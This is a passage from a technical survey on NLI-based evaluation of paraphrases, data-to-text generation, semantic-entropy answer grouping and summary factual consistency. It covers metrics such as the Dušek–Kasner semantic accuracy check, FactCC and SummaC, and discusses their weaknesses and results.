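They used the human attempts to test a paraphrase detector, a smaller RoBERTa model trained on pairs of tweets that link to the same page. They measured performance by Matthews correlation, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.358 on an established set of news paraphrases but only 0.218 on a held-out part of the new dataset. Its F1 score there was 0.743, below the random baseline of 0.777, which a detector would get by calling every pair a paraphrase. Adding 3,746 of the human attempts to the training data raised the Matthews correlation to 0.440, and adding the machine-written attempts as well raised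 it to 0.525.

These gains are hard to interpret because an NLI model labelled both the attempts added to the training data and those used for testing. A detector that learns to imitate the NLI model improves on this test even where the NLI model is wrong. The NLI model misjudged "Fracture a leg!" because it missed the idiom. It also rejected a rewrite that changed "Fort Lauderdale" to "Fort Lauderdale, Florida", which most readers would accept because they know where the city is. The workers could check the reward and revise their sentence before submitting, so they had an incentive to find wording that the model would accept, even if the meaning changed.

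The same circularity affects the comparison by Babakov and colleagues, which includes this dataset among its nine. The NLI model that had labelled the dataset also ranked first on it, with its scores in the two directions combined by the harmonic mean. The Mutual Implication Score starts from that model too, so its average on paraphrases is probably a little too favourable. Human labels for even a few hundred of the pairs would show how much the detectors had really improved.

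### Why copying the input gets full marks

Every text entails itself. A system that returns its input unchanged therefore gets a near-perfect score for mutual entailment, although it has not paraphrased anything. The usual remedy is to reward different wording as well. Sancheti and colleagues measure diversity as

$$\text{diversity} = 1-\text{BLEU}(\text{paraphrase},\ \text{original})$$

which is 0 for a copy. They leave out BLEU's penalty for short texts, since otherwise a system could raise its diversity by writing very little.

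Multiplying the entailment and diversity scores penalizes copies more reliably than adding them. The reward in the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task multiplies the two, so a copy with a BLEURT score of 1 would get almost nothing. Sancheti and colleagues add their scores, with weights of 0.4 for entailment, 0.4 for similarity of meaning and 0.2 for diversity. With the weighted sum alone, a copy would get 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.8, while a good paraphrase with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 would get only 0.76. They avoid this by setting the reward to zero if the similarity is above 0.98 or below 0.3.

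iBLEU, an established paraphrase metric, shows the problem with adding scores. It rewards overlap with a reference paraphrase and subtracts a penalty, with a smaller weight, for overlap with the input. On the test set that Sancheti and colleagues used, copying the input scored 51.42 BLEU against the references, which gives an iBLEU of 0.8 × 51.42 − 0.2 × 100 = 21.1. Their system scored 14.4. The references share so many words with the inputs that the penalty was too small to offset the reward for copying.

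In *Don't lose the message while paraphrasing*, Babakov, Dale and colleagues (2023) rewrote requests to a digital assistant into informal English. For each sentence, they multiplied the Mutual Implication Score by measures of informality, fluency and whether names and times survived. To check the combined score, they also applied it to two useless systems, one that copied the source and one that listed only the names and times. If either had ranked well, they would have had reason to distrust the score.

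Sancheti and colleagues built their score to train a system that writes paraphrases with a chosen relation to the input: equivalent, more general or more specific. When they rewarded only the entailment relation, the NLI classifier assigned the requested relation to 96.8% of outputs, compared with 81.6% of human-written paraphrases. Such a large gap suggests that the system had learned shortcuts. Its more general version of a sentence about a shirtless man escorting a horse along a road was "a shirtless man escorts it". Even with rewards for similarity and diversity, it made sentences more specific by adding irrelevant words, as in "four girls do backbends and play outside with mexico".

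To discourage this, they trained a second classifier to guess the relation from the output alone and subtracted its confidence from the reward whenever it guessed correctly. The classifier's rate of agreement fell to 68.6%, but the outputs became more sensible. In a hand check of 25 outputs per system, 64% had the requested relation, compared with 48% for a system trained directly on example paraphrases. The difference is only four outputs, which is weak evidence that the method is better.

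### Paraphrases written by language models

Language models often write paraphrases that are longer and more elaborate than the original, which makes surface similarity even less reliable. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, had a Mistral model produce two versions of each of about 83,000 texts: a rewrite in a different style with all the facts intact, and a near-copy with one fact changed. In one example, the near-copy replaces a magnesium surface with a beryllium one. An embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, placed the near-copy closer to the original than the rewrite in 99.58% of 8,327 test cases. Training on such examples reduced this to about 71%.

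The training also made the embeddings less useful for entailment. The accuracy of a simple classifier that used them to assign the three labels on SNLI fell from 71% to 53%. Adeola's explanation is that the training rewards texts for containing exactly the same facts, whereas a hypothesis can leave out much of what its premise states.

Adeola compared only embedding models. Chen and Eger tested an NLI scorer on the same kind of choice, but with shorter texts, and it did much better. The Mistral rewrites average 574 words, against 116 for the originals, and NLI models are trained mainly on single sentences and short passages, so their advantage may be smaller on these rewrites.

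### Grouping answers to measure uncertainty

Mutual entailment can also help estimate how sure a language model is of an answer. If the model answers the same question ten times and the answers mean different things, it is probably guessing. Counting different wordings would overstate the uncertainty, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) traces to Kuhn and colleagues (2023), solves this by grouping the answers by meaning and then measuring how widely they are spread over the groups:

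$$H = -\sum_{g} p(g)\,\ln p(g)$$

In the original version, $p(g)$ depends on the probabilities the language model assigned to the answers in group $g$. A simpler version uses the share of answers in the group. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a common way to form the groups, in which each new answer joins an existing group if it and the group's representative entail each other, and otherwise starts a new one.

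Suppose that seven of ten answers are "Paris" in various wordings, two are "Lyon" and one is "Marseille". The entropy is 0.80. If the NLI model wrongly splits the seven correct answers into groups of four and three, the entropy rises to 1.28, and the language model appears less certain than it is. Wrongly merging "Paris" with "Lyon" would have the opposite effect.

Checks have found the grouping fairly accurate for short answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports 94% accuracy on Llama 3.1's answers to 100 questions, with ten answers per question. Most of the errors separated answers that belonged together, often wordy ways of saying "I don't know". *Anchor and Check* (2026) used a small NLI model and found that 8% of 200 merged pairs were clearly wrong. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size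 for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared several methods with groups made by people. The NLI model's pairwise agreement with the human groups was 0.85 and 0.89 in two settings, while a language model given the same task reached 0.84 and 0.80.

Differences in length cause more trouble. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, collected 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." NLI models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. This is compatible with the 94% accuracy because they chose pairs likely to cause errors, while ten answers from one model to one question tend to have a similar form. The result suggests that the grouping will get worse when answers vary in length.

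As a replacement, they trained an encoder that reads each answer together with the question and learns to place correct answers close together and incorrect ones further away. Using it in existing uncertainty methods improved results in 120 of 126 test settings. The best version had an average ROC AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. The encoder also needs less computation because it processes each answer once, whereas comparing all pairs of ten answers in both directions takes 90 runs of an NLI model.

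Better grouping does not help when a language model gives the same wrong answer ten times, because the entropy is then zero. This may partly explain why semantic entropy alone reached a ROC AUC of only 0.595 for detecting hallucinations in *BEACON* (2026), although it was the most useful of the many signals the system combined.

### Accepting a rewrite only when the meaning survives

A program that rewrites text can use mutual entailment to decide whether to keep the result. In *BiCon-Gate*, Park and Zubiaga (2026) apply this to fact-checking in conversations. A claim such as "He recorded it in 1956" is hard to look up, so their system replaces the pronouns with names from earlier turns. But if it picks the wrong name, it checks a different claim from the one the speaker made.

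Their gate compares the rewrite with the conversation and the original claim taken together. It takes the lower of the two entailment probabilities, $e$, and the higher of the two contradiction probabilities, $c$. It also measures the similarity $s$ between the vectors of the original and rewritten claims, and computes

$$\text{gate score} = 0.4\,e + 0.2\,s + 0.4\,(1-c)$$

With $e$ = 0.45, $s$ = 0.90 and $c$ = 0.10, the score is 0.72. The system keeps the rewrite if the score is at least 0.70 and otherwise returns to the original claim.

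This is looser than requiring entailment both ways. If the vectors match perfectly and there is no sign of contradiction, a rewrite passes with an entailment probability of only 0.25 in the weaker direction. Some leniency is necessary, because in one direction a single rewritten sentence must entail a whole stretch of conversation, which it rarely could. Park and Zubiaga also apply temperature scaling with $T$ = 4.96, which would turn an entailment score of 0.844 into about 0.45.

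On DialFact, the gate kept 47% of the rewrites. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the three verdicts, multiplied by 100:

| Claim given to the fact-checker | With the correct evidence supplied | With evidence the system found itself |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.09 | 22.60 |
| Always rewritten | 61.85 | 20.73 |
| Rewritten only if the gate accepts | 62.93 | 23.22 |

When the system had to find its own evidence, rewriting every claim lowered the score, but using only the rewrites that passed the gate raised it slightly. Park and Zubiaga also had a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, rewrite each claim in one step. Using all of its rewrites lowered the score with correct evidence to 56.93, and the gate rejected more than 99% of them.

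## Scoring text generated from data for omissions and hallucinations

An NLI model compares two texts, but many systems write from data, such as a list of a restaurant's features. Researchers must turn this data into sentences before they can check the output by entailment in both directions. Dušek and Kasner (2020) did this with very simple templates in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*. Their metric tests for semantic accuracy, which means that a text states all of the input facts and no others.

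### How the metric works

The input is a set of (subject, predicate, object) triples, such as (Blue Spice, area, riverside). A template for the predicate, with gaps for the subject and object, turns each triple into a sentence. The template for "area" produces "Blue Spice is located in the riverside". Predicates without their own template use a universal one, "The *predicate* of *subject* is *object*".

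The metric then uses a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MultiNLI, with no further training:

1. To find omissions, it takes the generated text as the premise and each fact in turn as the hypothesis. Any fact that fails the check counts as omitted.
2. To find hallucinations, it joins all the facts into one premise and takes the whole generated text as the hypothesis. If this check fails, the text contains a hallucination.
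3. A check passes if entailment is the most probable of the three labels. The verdict is "OK", "omission", "hallucination" or both errors together, and the lowest entailment probability from any check serves as a confidence score.

Dušek and Kasner illustrate this with two facts, that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

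| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | "Blue Spice is a pub." | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.87 | Omission |
| Generated text | "Blue Spice is located in the riverside." | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Passes |
| Both facts | Generated text | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.72 | Hallucination |

The text leaves out the pub and adds the children, so the verdict is both errors, with a confidence score of 0.04.

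The model gives the pub fact a contradiction probability of 0.87, although the right label is neutral because a place that welcomes children may or may not be a pub. The mistake doesn't change the result here, since a check fails whether the top label is neutral or contradiction. A scorer based on $e-c$, however, would give −0.83 instead of a value near zero.

The metric doesn't distinguish a missing fact from a misstated one. If the text had put Blue Spice in the city centre, the riverside fact would have failed the first kind of check and the text would have failed the second, so the metric would again have reported both an omission and a hallucination. It identifies each omitted fact but not which words are hallucinated, because it checks the whole text for hallucinations at once.

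### Agreement with people and with a handcrafted script

Dušek and Kasner tested the metric on two datasets. WebNLG has triples about people, places and other subjects from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Crowdworkers had rated each text on a three-point scale for how well it expressed its data, and an average of at least 2.5 counted as correct. E2E has descriptions of restaurants. Dušek and Kasner compared the metric's results on most of these with those of a script that looks for handwritten patterns, but they had expert labels for two smaller sets.

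The third column below shows the accuracy of a baseline that labels every text correct. It follows from the precision and recall that Dušek and Kasner report.

| Texts | Standard of comparison | Calling every text correct | Metric | Metric with only the universal template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,230 WebNLG texts | Crowdworkers | about 47% | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| 13,230 E2E system outputs | Script | about 65% | 93.3% | 87.4% |
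| 400 E2E outputs from one system, TGen | Experts | 90.5% | 97.8% | 83.3% |
| 200 E2E texts written by people | Experts | 60.0% | 70.0% | 64.0% |

On WebNLG, the confidence score had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the human ratings, compared with 0.59 for BLEU and 0.73 for METEOR. It therefore did about as well as these word-matching metrics without needing reference texts. Its accuracy hardly depended on the number of input facts, though WebNLG inputs have at most seven.

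On the two sets with expert labels, the metric did worse on texts written by people than on TGen's outputs, partly because people vary their wording more. It caught 36 of 38 faulty TGen outputs and raised seven false alarms, but it caught only 50 of 80 faulty texts written by people and raised 30 false alarms. Some of the errors on the latter came from a single value, "restaurant", which the data records unreliably. Ignoring that value raised accuracy to 76.5% and the share of faulty texts caught to 97.6%. The handcrafted script reached 88.5% accuracy on the same texts without ignoring the value, but it works only for E2E.

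Some of the metric's apparent errors were mistakes by the crowdworkers or the script it was compared with. Dušek and Kasner reviewed 100 disagreements from each dataset and judged the metric right in 42 on WebNLG and 45 on E2E. For example, the script reported an omission because it didn't recognise "for all the family" as meaning that a restaurant is family-friendly. If these proportions hold for all the disagreements, accuracy rises to about 87% on WebNLG and 96% on E2E. These figures are optimistic because they assume the metric was right whenever it agreed with the crowdworkers or the script.

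### Poor templates and loosely worded values

Inaccurate templates contributed to 22 of the 100 WebNLG disagreements. Dušek and Kasner had extracted the templates automatically from descriptions of single triples, and a template that suits one value can be wrong for another. The nationality template, "*subject* was *object*", works for "French" but also produced "René Goscinny was French people". Another template produced "One of the languages of Aenir is English language" for the novel *Aenir*. The generated text correctly said that *Aenir* is written in English, but the metric marked this as a hallucination because the template doesn't make clear that *Aenir* is a book.

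The extracted templates improved accuracy on WebNLG by less than one percentage point over the universal template. Writing templates by hand was more worthwhile, since E2E needed only eight and they reduced the false alarms on the TGen outputs from 66 to seven.

A good template doesn't help when the text expresses a value loosely. E2E texts often render a price range of "less than £20" as "cheap", and "not family-friendly" as "adult only". The metric rejects both. This is defensible by the ordinary meaning of the words, since a restaurant can be unsuitable for families and still admit children. But both are accepted ways of expressing the data in E2E, which a model can't learn from general sentence pairs. Such problems appeared in 40 of the 100 E2E disagreements. Dušek and Kasner suggest fine-tuning the model on a small amount of in-domain data.

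The metric can also be too lenient. It counted "a moderate restaurant" as stating that the prices are moderate, though few readers would understand the phrase that way.

### The metric in later work

Researchers still use the metric to compare systems. In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) trained language models to prefer reference texts to deliberately corrupted ones, and reported the lowest entailment probability as their "NLI Score". For Llama 2 7B, their method raised the score from 79.4 to 83.4 on WebNLG and from 46.4 to 51.9 on ToTTo, where the task is to describe highlighted cells in a Wikipedia table. Duong and colleagues had used the score to choose their training settings, so these gains alone are weak evidence. But people who compared 125 pairs of ToTTo descriptions preferred the new model's version in 40% of cases and the ordinary model's in 15%, with the rest tied.

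The scores are hard to compare across datasets. The same ordinary model scored 92.6 on E2E but only 39.1 on FeTaQA, where it answers questions about tables. An answer doesn't have to repeat every relevant cell, so the low score probably reflects the strictness of the omission check as well as real errors.

Taking the minimum also lets a text that omits one fact out of seven score as low as a text that omits all seven. *XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026) used a less strict version of the metric as a baseline. This version averages the omission checks to get recall, uses the hallucination check as precision, and takes their harmonic mean. For Blue Spice, recall is 0.505 and precision is 0.11, so the score is 0.18 instead of 0.04.

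Their own metric replaces the NLI model with a language model fine-tuned to label each input fact as correct, incorrect or omitted, and to list any extra facts in the text. It then calculates

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct}+\text{extra}+\text{incorrect}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct}+\text{omitted}+\text{incorrect}}$$

Suppose the data contains five facts about Marie Curie. The text states three correctly, gives her birthplace as Krakow instead of Warsaw, omits the year of her death, and adds two facts, her move to Paris and her husband. Precision is 3/6 and recall is 3/5. Unlike the NLI metric, this method distinguishes the wrong birthplace from the missing year and identifies the additions.

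Efimov-Zhang and colleagues compared the methods with human judgements on both datasets. The first column of figures gives the Spearman correlation with human scores that combine precision and recall. The other columns give F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for predicting whether people had labelled an E2E text as correct, missing something or containing an addition.

| Method | WebNLG correlation | E2E: correct | E2E: missing | E2E: added |
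|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI metric | 0.733 | 89.4 | 77.5 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.328 | 61.6 | 49.2 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 0.785 | – | – | – |
| XQDT with Qwen3-8B | 0.896 | 89.4 | 75.7 | 23.3 |

XQDT has a clear advantage on WebNLG, but the table shows only its best version. Of the eleven models that Efimov-Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned, three, including one with 14 billion parameters, had a lower correlation than the NLI metric. On E2E the NLI metric is still competitive, which Efimov-Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to its handmade templates. However, the E2E labels are an unreliable standard. Annotators hardly agreed on which texts contained additions, and Dušek and Kasner had avoided the crowdsourced labels because those labels overstated the number of errors.

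### Asking a language model instead

Dušek has since used a language-model judge for the same two checks. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B one yes-or-no question about unsupported facts and another about omissions. It flagged omissions in 53% of WebNLG texts by BART, a fine-tuned model, and in 8% of texts by Llama itself. Experts checked a random sample of 100 inputs and found omissions in 25% of BART's texts and 6% of Llama's. The judge ranked the two systems in the same order as the experts, but its omission rate for BART was probably too high.

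*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* used a judge much like the NLI omission check, with a separate question for each triple. T5 had left out at least one fact in 11 of 110 texts. DeepSeek found ten of those 11, and GLM found nine. The judges were much worse at noticing plausible additions, flagging only one of the 12 texts in which people found unsupported elaborations. The study didn't include the NLI metric, which might have caught more of them because it readily rejects wording that goes beyond the data.

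Other judges flag too many texts. In the E2E comparison by Efimov-Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B found 80% of the texts labelled as containing additions, but fewer than 5% of the texts it flagged had that label. When a judge replaces an NLI model, the strictness of the hallucination check therefore depends on the choice of judge and prompt.

### When the system has to choose what to say

The omission check is suitable only when a good text should state every input fact. A weather forecast or a report on a hockey match should leave out most of the data, so the check would penalise good writing. For such cases, Dušek and Kasner recommend checking only for hallucinations, or checking for both omissions and hallucinations against the facts the system selected, if it records them. If only hallucinations are checked, a system can score well by generating very little text.

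Long inputs are a further obstacle. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) uses a benchmark whose weather data averages about 3,300 tokens (words or pieces of words). RoBERTa accepts at most 512, so the facts would not fit into one premise.

Song and colleagues instead had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mark each faulty passage and classify the error, for example as an incorrect fact or as a statement that the data cannot confirm. They scored coverage separately to check that systems with few errors were not simply writing less. When people annotated 240 of the texts, their ranking of the systems had a Pearson correlation above 0.90 with GPT-5.1's. The annotators agreed well on incorrect facts but poorly on statements that the data cannot confirm.

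## Scoring summaries sentence by sentence

A summary needs only one of the two checks for text generated from data, the check for hallucinations. But its source is usually a whole article, and NLI models learn mostly from premises of one or two sentences. An obvious remedy is to compare the summary with its source sentence by sentence. Researchers tried this in 2019 and got poor results, and it took about two years to work out why and get good ones.

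### The first attempt

In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) hoped to use NLI to prevent errors as well as find them. Crowdworkers checked 100 summaries from each of three systems that summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles, and found errors in 8%, 25% and 26%. One summary read "prince george is due to give birth to her second child", although in the article it was the duchess who was about to give birth, which would make Prince George an older brother. ROUGE scores did not reflect these errors, since the system that made the fewest also scored lowest.

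A summarisation system considers many candidate summaries before it outputs one, so Falke and colleagues had an NLI model score the candidates and choose the best. For a source document $D$ and a summary with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the score is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,\max_{d \in D}\, e(d, s_j)$$

Here $e(d, s_j)$ is the entailment score with the source sentence $d$ as premise and the summary sentence $s_j$ as hypothesis. The formula takes the maximum over source sentences because one supporting sentence is enough, and the mean over summary sentences because all of them need support.

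They tried five NLI models, four of them networks that predate BERT. They tested the models on 107 articles, each with five candidate summaries, including at least one correct and one incorrect. From the same material they made a simpler test of 373 source sentences, each with a correct and an incorrect summary sentence.

| Chosen by | Articles with an incorrect summary on top | Incorrect replaced by correct | Correct replaced by incorrect | Sentence pairs in the wrong order |
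|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation system alone | 42.1% | – | – | – |
| Random choice | 50.7% | 16 | 26 | 50.0% |
| Decomposable attention | 51.4% | 13 | 23 | 42.6% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoders | 45.8% | 18 | 22 | 37.3% |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 23 | 20 | 32.4% |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 24 | 20 | 41.3% |
| BERT | 28.0% | 25 | 10 | 35.9% |
| People | – | – | – | 16.1% |

BERT removed a third of the errors, but the decomposable attention model did no better than random choice. ESIM and InferSent made almost as many summaries worse as they improved, so their small gains could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on NLI data was also a poor predictor of how well a model chose summaries. InferSent was less accurate on MultiNLI than the shortcut-stacked encoders, yet it chose better summaries.

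Falke and colleagues then applied the method to 100 test articles, this time choosing among 100 candidates for each. They used ESIM because they did not yet have the BERT model. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%, as 11 summaries improved and 14 got worse. The difference is too small to show that ESIM did harm, but ESIM did not reduce errors in this test.

One of the 373 pairs shows how badly the models could go wrong. The source sentence reports that a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife had opened for inspection a day after his death. The correct summary sentence mentions only that the home was built for the couple. The incorrect one is "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". The entailment scores were:

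| Model | Correct sentence | Incorrect sentence |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 34% | 99% |
| Decomposable attention | 86% | 96% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoders | 54% | 99% |
| ESIM | 94% | 96% |
| BERT | 99% | 96% |

Only BERT scored the correct sentence above the incorrect one, and any reasonable threshold would have accepted both. Every word of the incorrect sentence occurs in the source, and Falke and colleagues suspected that the models relied on such overlap. They also pointed out that SNLI and MultiNLI contain little text that resembles news reports.

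### Training on errors made by rule

In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) thought that splitting the source was a mistake. A summary sentence may combine several parts of an article, and a source sentence may contain a pronoun that makes sense only with the previous sentence. Their model, FactCC, compares each summary sentence with the entire article.

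No training data of this kind existed, so they generated it. A program picks a sentence from a news article and may paraphrase it by translating it into another language and back. Both the original sentence and the paraphrase count as correct. To make an incorrect version, the program negates the sentence or swaps a name, number or pronoun, for example changing a $12.6 million lien to $3.45 million. It also repeats or drops random words to train the model to handle clumsy output. This produced about a million examples, half of them incorrect.

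The researchers labelled 503 sentences from real summaries as a test set. FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74.2%, while the same BERT network trained on MultiNLI reached 51.5%, barely above chance. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged NLI because they had removed the neutral pairs from MultiNLI, so the training data had no examples of plausible content that the premise neither supports nor contradicts. FactCC ranked 30.0% of the 373 sentence pairs in the wrong order, slightly fewer than ESIM.

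Rules can produce only the kinds of error that someone has thought of. Kryściński and colleagues found that most of FactCC's mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people notice at once but are hard to generate by rule. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (Goyal and Durrett, 2020) reports a similar weakness in a model trained on sentences with randomly swapped words. The model was 98.5% accurate on further sentences of the same kind but 29.6% accurate on sentences with harmless synonyms, because it treated most of the rewording as error.

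### Weak models and long premises

Newer NLI models soon did much better on the 373 pairs. Barrantes and Herudek (2020), in *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI and Adversarial NLI and got 82.6% of the pairs in the right order. Goyal and Durrett trained ELECTRA, another pretrained model, on MultiNLI alone and got 82.0%. People got 83.9%. Even BERT reached 71% and 72% in these two studies, up from 64% in the original, so its earlier score was probably due in part to how Falke and colleagues had trained or run it.

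Goyal and Durrett also trained a model to check each grammatical relation in a sentence separately, such as which noun is the subject of "give birth". It classified 83.6% of the pairs correctly and can identify which relation is wrong. They found that as ordinary NLI models trained, accuracy on MultiNLI rose steadily while accuracy on the summary pairs fluctuated. A developer who stops training when NLI accuracy is highest may therefore end up with a mediocre scorer.

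Some of the remaining errors came from questionable test pairs. Barrantes and Herudek list a pair in which the "correct" sentence has Nicolas Sarkozy's alliance winning "the departmental elections" and the "incorrect" one has it winning "departmental elections", a difference few readers would call an error. In another pair the model was clearly wrong. A man called Saleh had talked about a masked militant who appears in several videos, and the model strongly favoured the summary in which Saleh himself appears in them.

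A model that did well on sentence pairs did not necessarily do well on whole articles. In *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020), Mishra, Patel and colleagues used one RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI and changed only how they fed it the source. Premises in MultiNLI average 22 words, while the articles in the FactCC test average 546.

| Test | Whole article as premise | Article split into sentences |
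|---|---|---|
| FactCC test set, balanced accuracy | 51.9% | 69.9% |
| 107 articles, correct summary on top | 49.5% | 66.4% |

With whole articles, the model performed close to chance on both tests, even though it ordered 82% of the sentence pairs correctly. One remedy was to split the source, but Mishra and colleagues instead trained a model on long premises. They took RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension questions on passages averaging 271 words, and turned each question and possible answer into a statement that the passage does or does not support. Without splitting the articles, the model trained on this data reached 86.6% on the FactCC test set and ranked a correct summary first for 75.7% of the 107 articles.

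### The pair matrix

In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) returned to sentence pairs with stronger models and a larger test. They attributed the earlier failures to giving whole documents to models trained on sentences. This fits the MultiNLI model's poor result in the FactCC study, but not the results of Falke and colleagues, who had already compared single sentences using the same formula as the simpler of the two SummaC scorers. The main problem in Falke's study was the NLI models. When Laban and colleagues put the old decomposable attention model into their scorer, balanced accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 72.1% for the best model.

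Both SummaC scorers begin by running the NLI model on every combination of a source sentence and a summary sentence. The entailment scores form a matrix with a row for each source sentence and a column for each summary sentence. The example in the paper is about Mars. The table paraphrases the sentences, which come from the page that accompanies the *SummaC* software:

| Source sentence | Summary, first sentence: Arcadia Planitia has odd patterns | Second sentence: judging by the patterns, it may consist of glaciers | Third sentence: it is therefore an ideal place for later missions |
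|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists are studying Mars and looking for landing sites | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| One possible site, Arcadia Planitia, has strange winding features | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The shapes could be signs of glaciers | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Arcadia Planitia is in the northern lowlands | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The simpler scorer, SummaC-ZS (for "zero-shot", since it needs no training), averages the highest value for each of the three summary sentences, (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04)/3 = 0.67. Without the last sentence, the score would be 0.985. The source supports calling the place a possible landing site but not an ideal one, and the matrix shows which sentence lacks support. An NLI model given the whole source and summary at once assigned entailment a probability of 0.91.

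The mean can hide a bad sentence in a longer summary. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the mean is still 0.89. Taking the lowest score would expose the bad sentence, but this method achieved only 68.8% on the benchmark, against 72.1% for the mean, presumably because a single mistake by the NLI model then gives a correct summary a low score. Averaging over source sentences instead of taking the maximum reduced the result to 62.8%, which is unsurprising because most of an article is unrelated to any given summary sentence.

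The software gives different numbers: 0.582 for the Mars summary, and 0.877 without the last sentence. In a copy of the code in RL4LMs, a library for training language models by reinforcement learning, the program by default subtracts the highest contradiction probability in each column from the highest entailment score, which may explain the difference. Two studies that report SummaC-ZS scores may therefore have used different formulas.

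### Using the whole column

The maximum depends on a single cell, so one wrongly high entailment score is enough to approve a false sentence. The second scorer, SummaC-Conv, uses all the values in a column. It sorts them into bins and counts how many fall into each. With five bins of width 0.2, the three columns of the Mars example become:

| Range of entailment scores | First sentence | Second sentence | Third sentence |
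|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A small layer then gives each summary sentence $j$ the score

$$s_j = \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h\, c_{hj}$$

where $c_{hj}$ is the count in bin $h$ and $w_h$ is a weight that the layer learns. The same weights apply to every sentence, which is why Laban and colleagues call it a convolution. The mean of the sentence scores is the score of the summary. The real scorer has 50 bins, so it has very few weights to learn, and 10,000 of the rule-made FactCC examples were enough to train it. The cost is that a low score is harder to explain, because the histogram no longer records which source sentence gave which value.

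To test the scorers, Laban and colleagues put six existing datasets of news summaries into a common format, with each summary labelled consistent or inconsistent. They used validation data to set a separate threshold for each method on each dataset. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. The summaries in XSumFaith follow the style of XSum and reword their sources heavily.

| Method | Average of six datasets | FactCC test set | XSumFaith | Documents per minute |
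|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI on the whole document | 61.3 | 61.3 | 57.5 | 6,200 |
| FactCC | 62.8 | 75.9 | 57.6 | 13,900 |
| Grammatical relations (Goyal and Durrett) | 64.2 | 75.9 | 50.8 | 755 |
| QuestEval | 69.4 | 66.6 | 62.1 | 22.7 |
| SummaC-ZS | 72.1 | 83.8 | 58.4 | 435 |
| SummaC-Conv | 74.4 | 89.5 | 66.4 | 433 |

QuestEval was the best of the methods that generate questions and compare the answers from the summary and the source. SummaC-Conv beat it by five points on average and ran 19 times as fast, although QuestEval did better on one dataset and about equally well on another. FactCC did well on its own test set but poorly elsewhere, as one would expect if its rules cover only some of the errors that summarisation systems make. The best average balanced accuracy was 74.4%, so the scorer still misjudged about a quarter of the summaries, averaged over the two classes.

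### How much the splitting contributes

The gap between 61.3% and 74.4% is not all due to splitting, because SummaC-Conv also had a better NLI model. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues varied the granularity with two NLI models, one trained on MultiNLI and the other on MultiNLI and VitaminC:

| Source unit | Summary unit | MultiNLI, ZS | MultiNLI, Conv | With VitaminC, ZS | With VitaminC, Conv |
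|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | Whole summary | 56.4 | – | 72.1 | – |
| Whole document | Sentence | 57.4 | – | 73.1 | – |
| Paragraph | Sentence | 65.2 | 64.7 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| Two sentences | Sentence | 71.2 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 74.7 |
| Sentence | Sentence | 70.3 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 74.4 |
| Sentence | Whole summary | 58.7 | 61.1 | 68.4 | 69.4 |

For the MultiNLI model, splitting raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to as much as 73.5%. It made almost no difference for the VitaminC model, with which SummaC-ZS scored 72.1% both with sentence pairs and with no splitting. The best SummaC-ZS result with that model came from comparing each summary sentence with the whole document, as FactCC does. Splitting the source therefore makes sense for a model that handles long premises badly, but users of other models would need to test whether it helps. The better model's advantage may not come entirely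 from VitaminC, since the two models also have different architectures, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

The bottom row shows the only arrangement to avoid with either model. A single source sentence can rarely entail a summary of several sentences, so the source units should be at least as large as the summary units.

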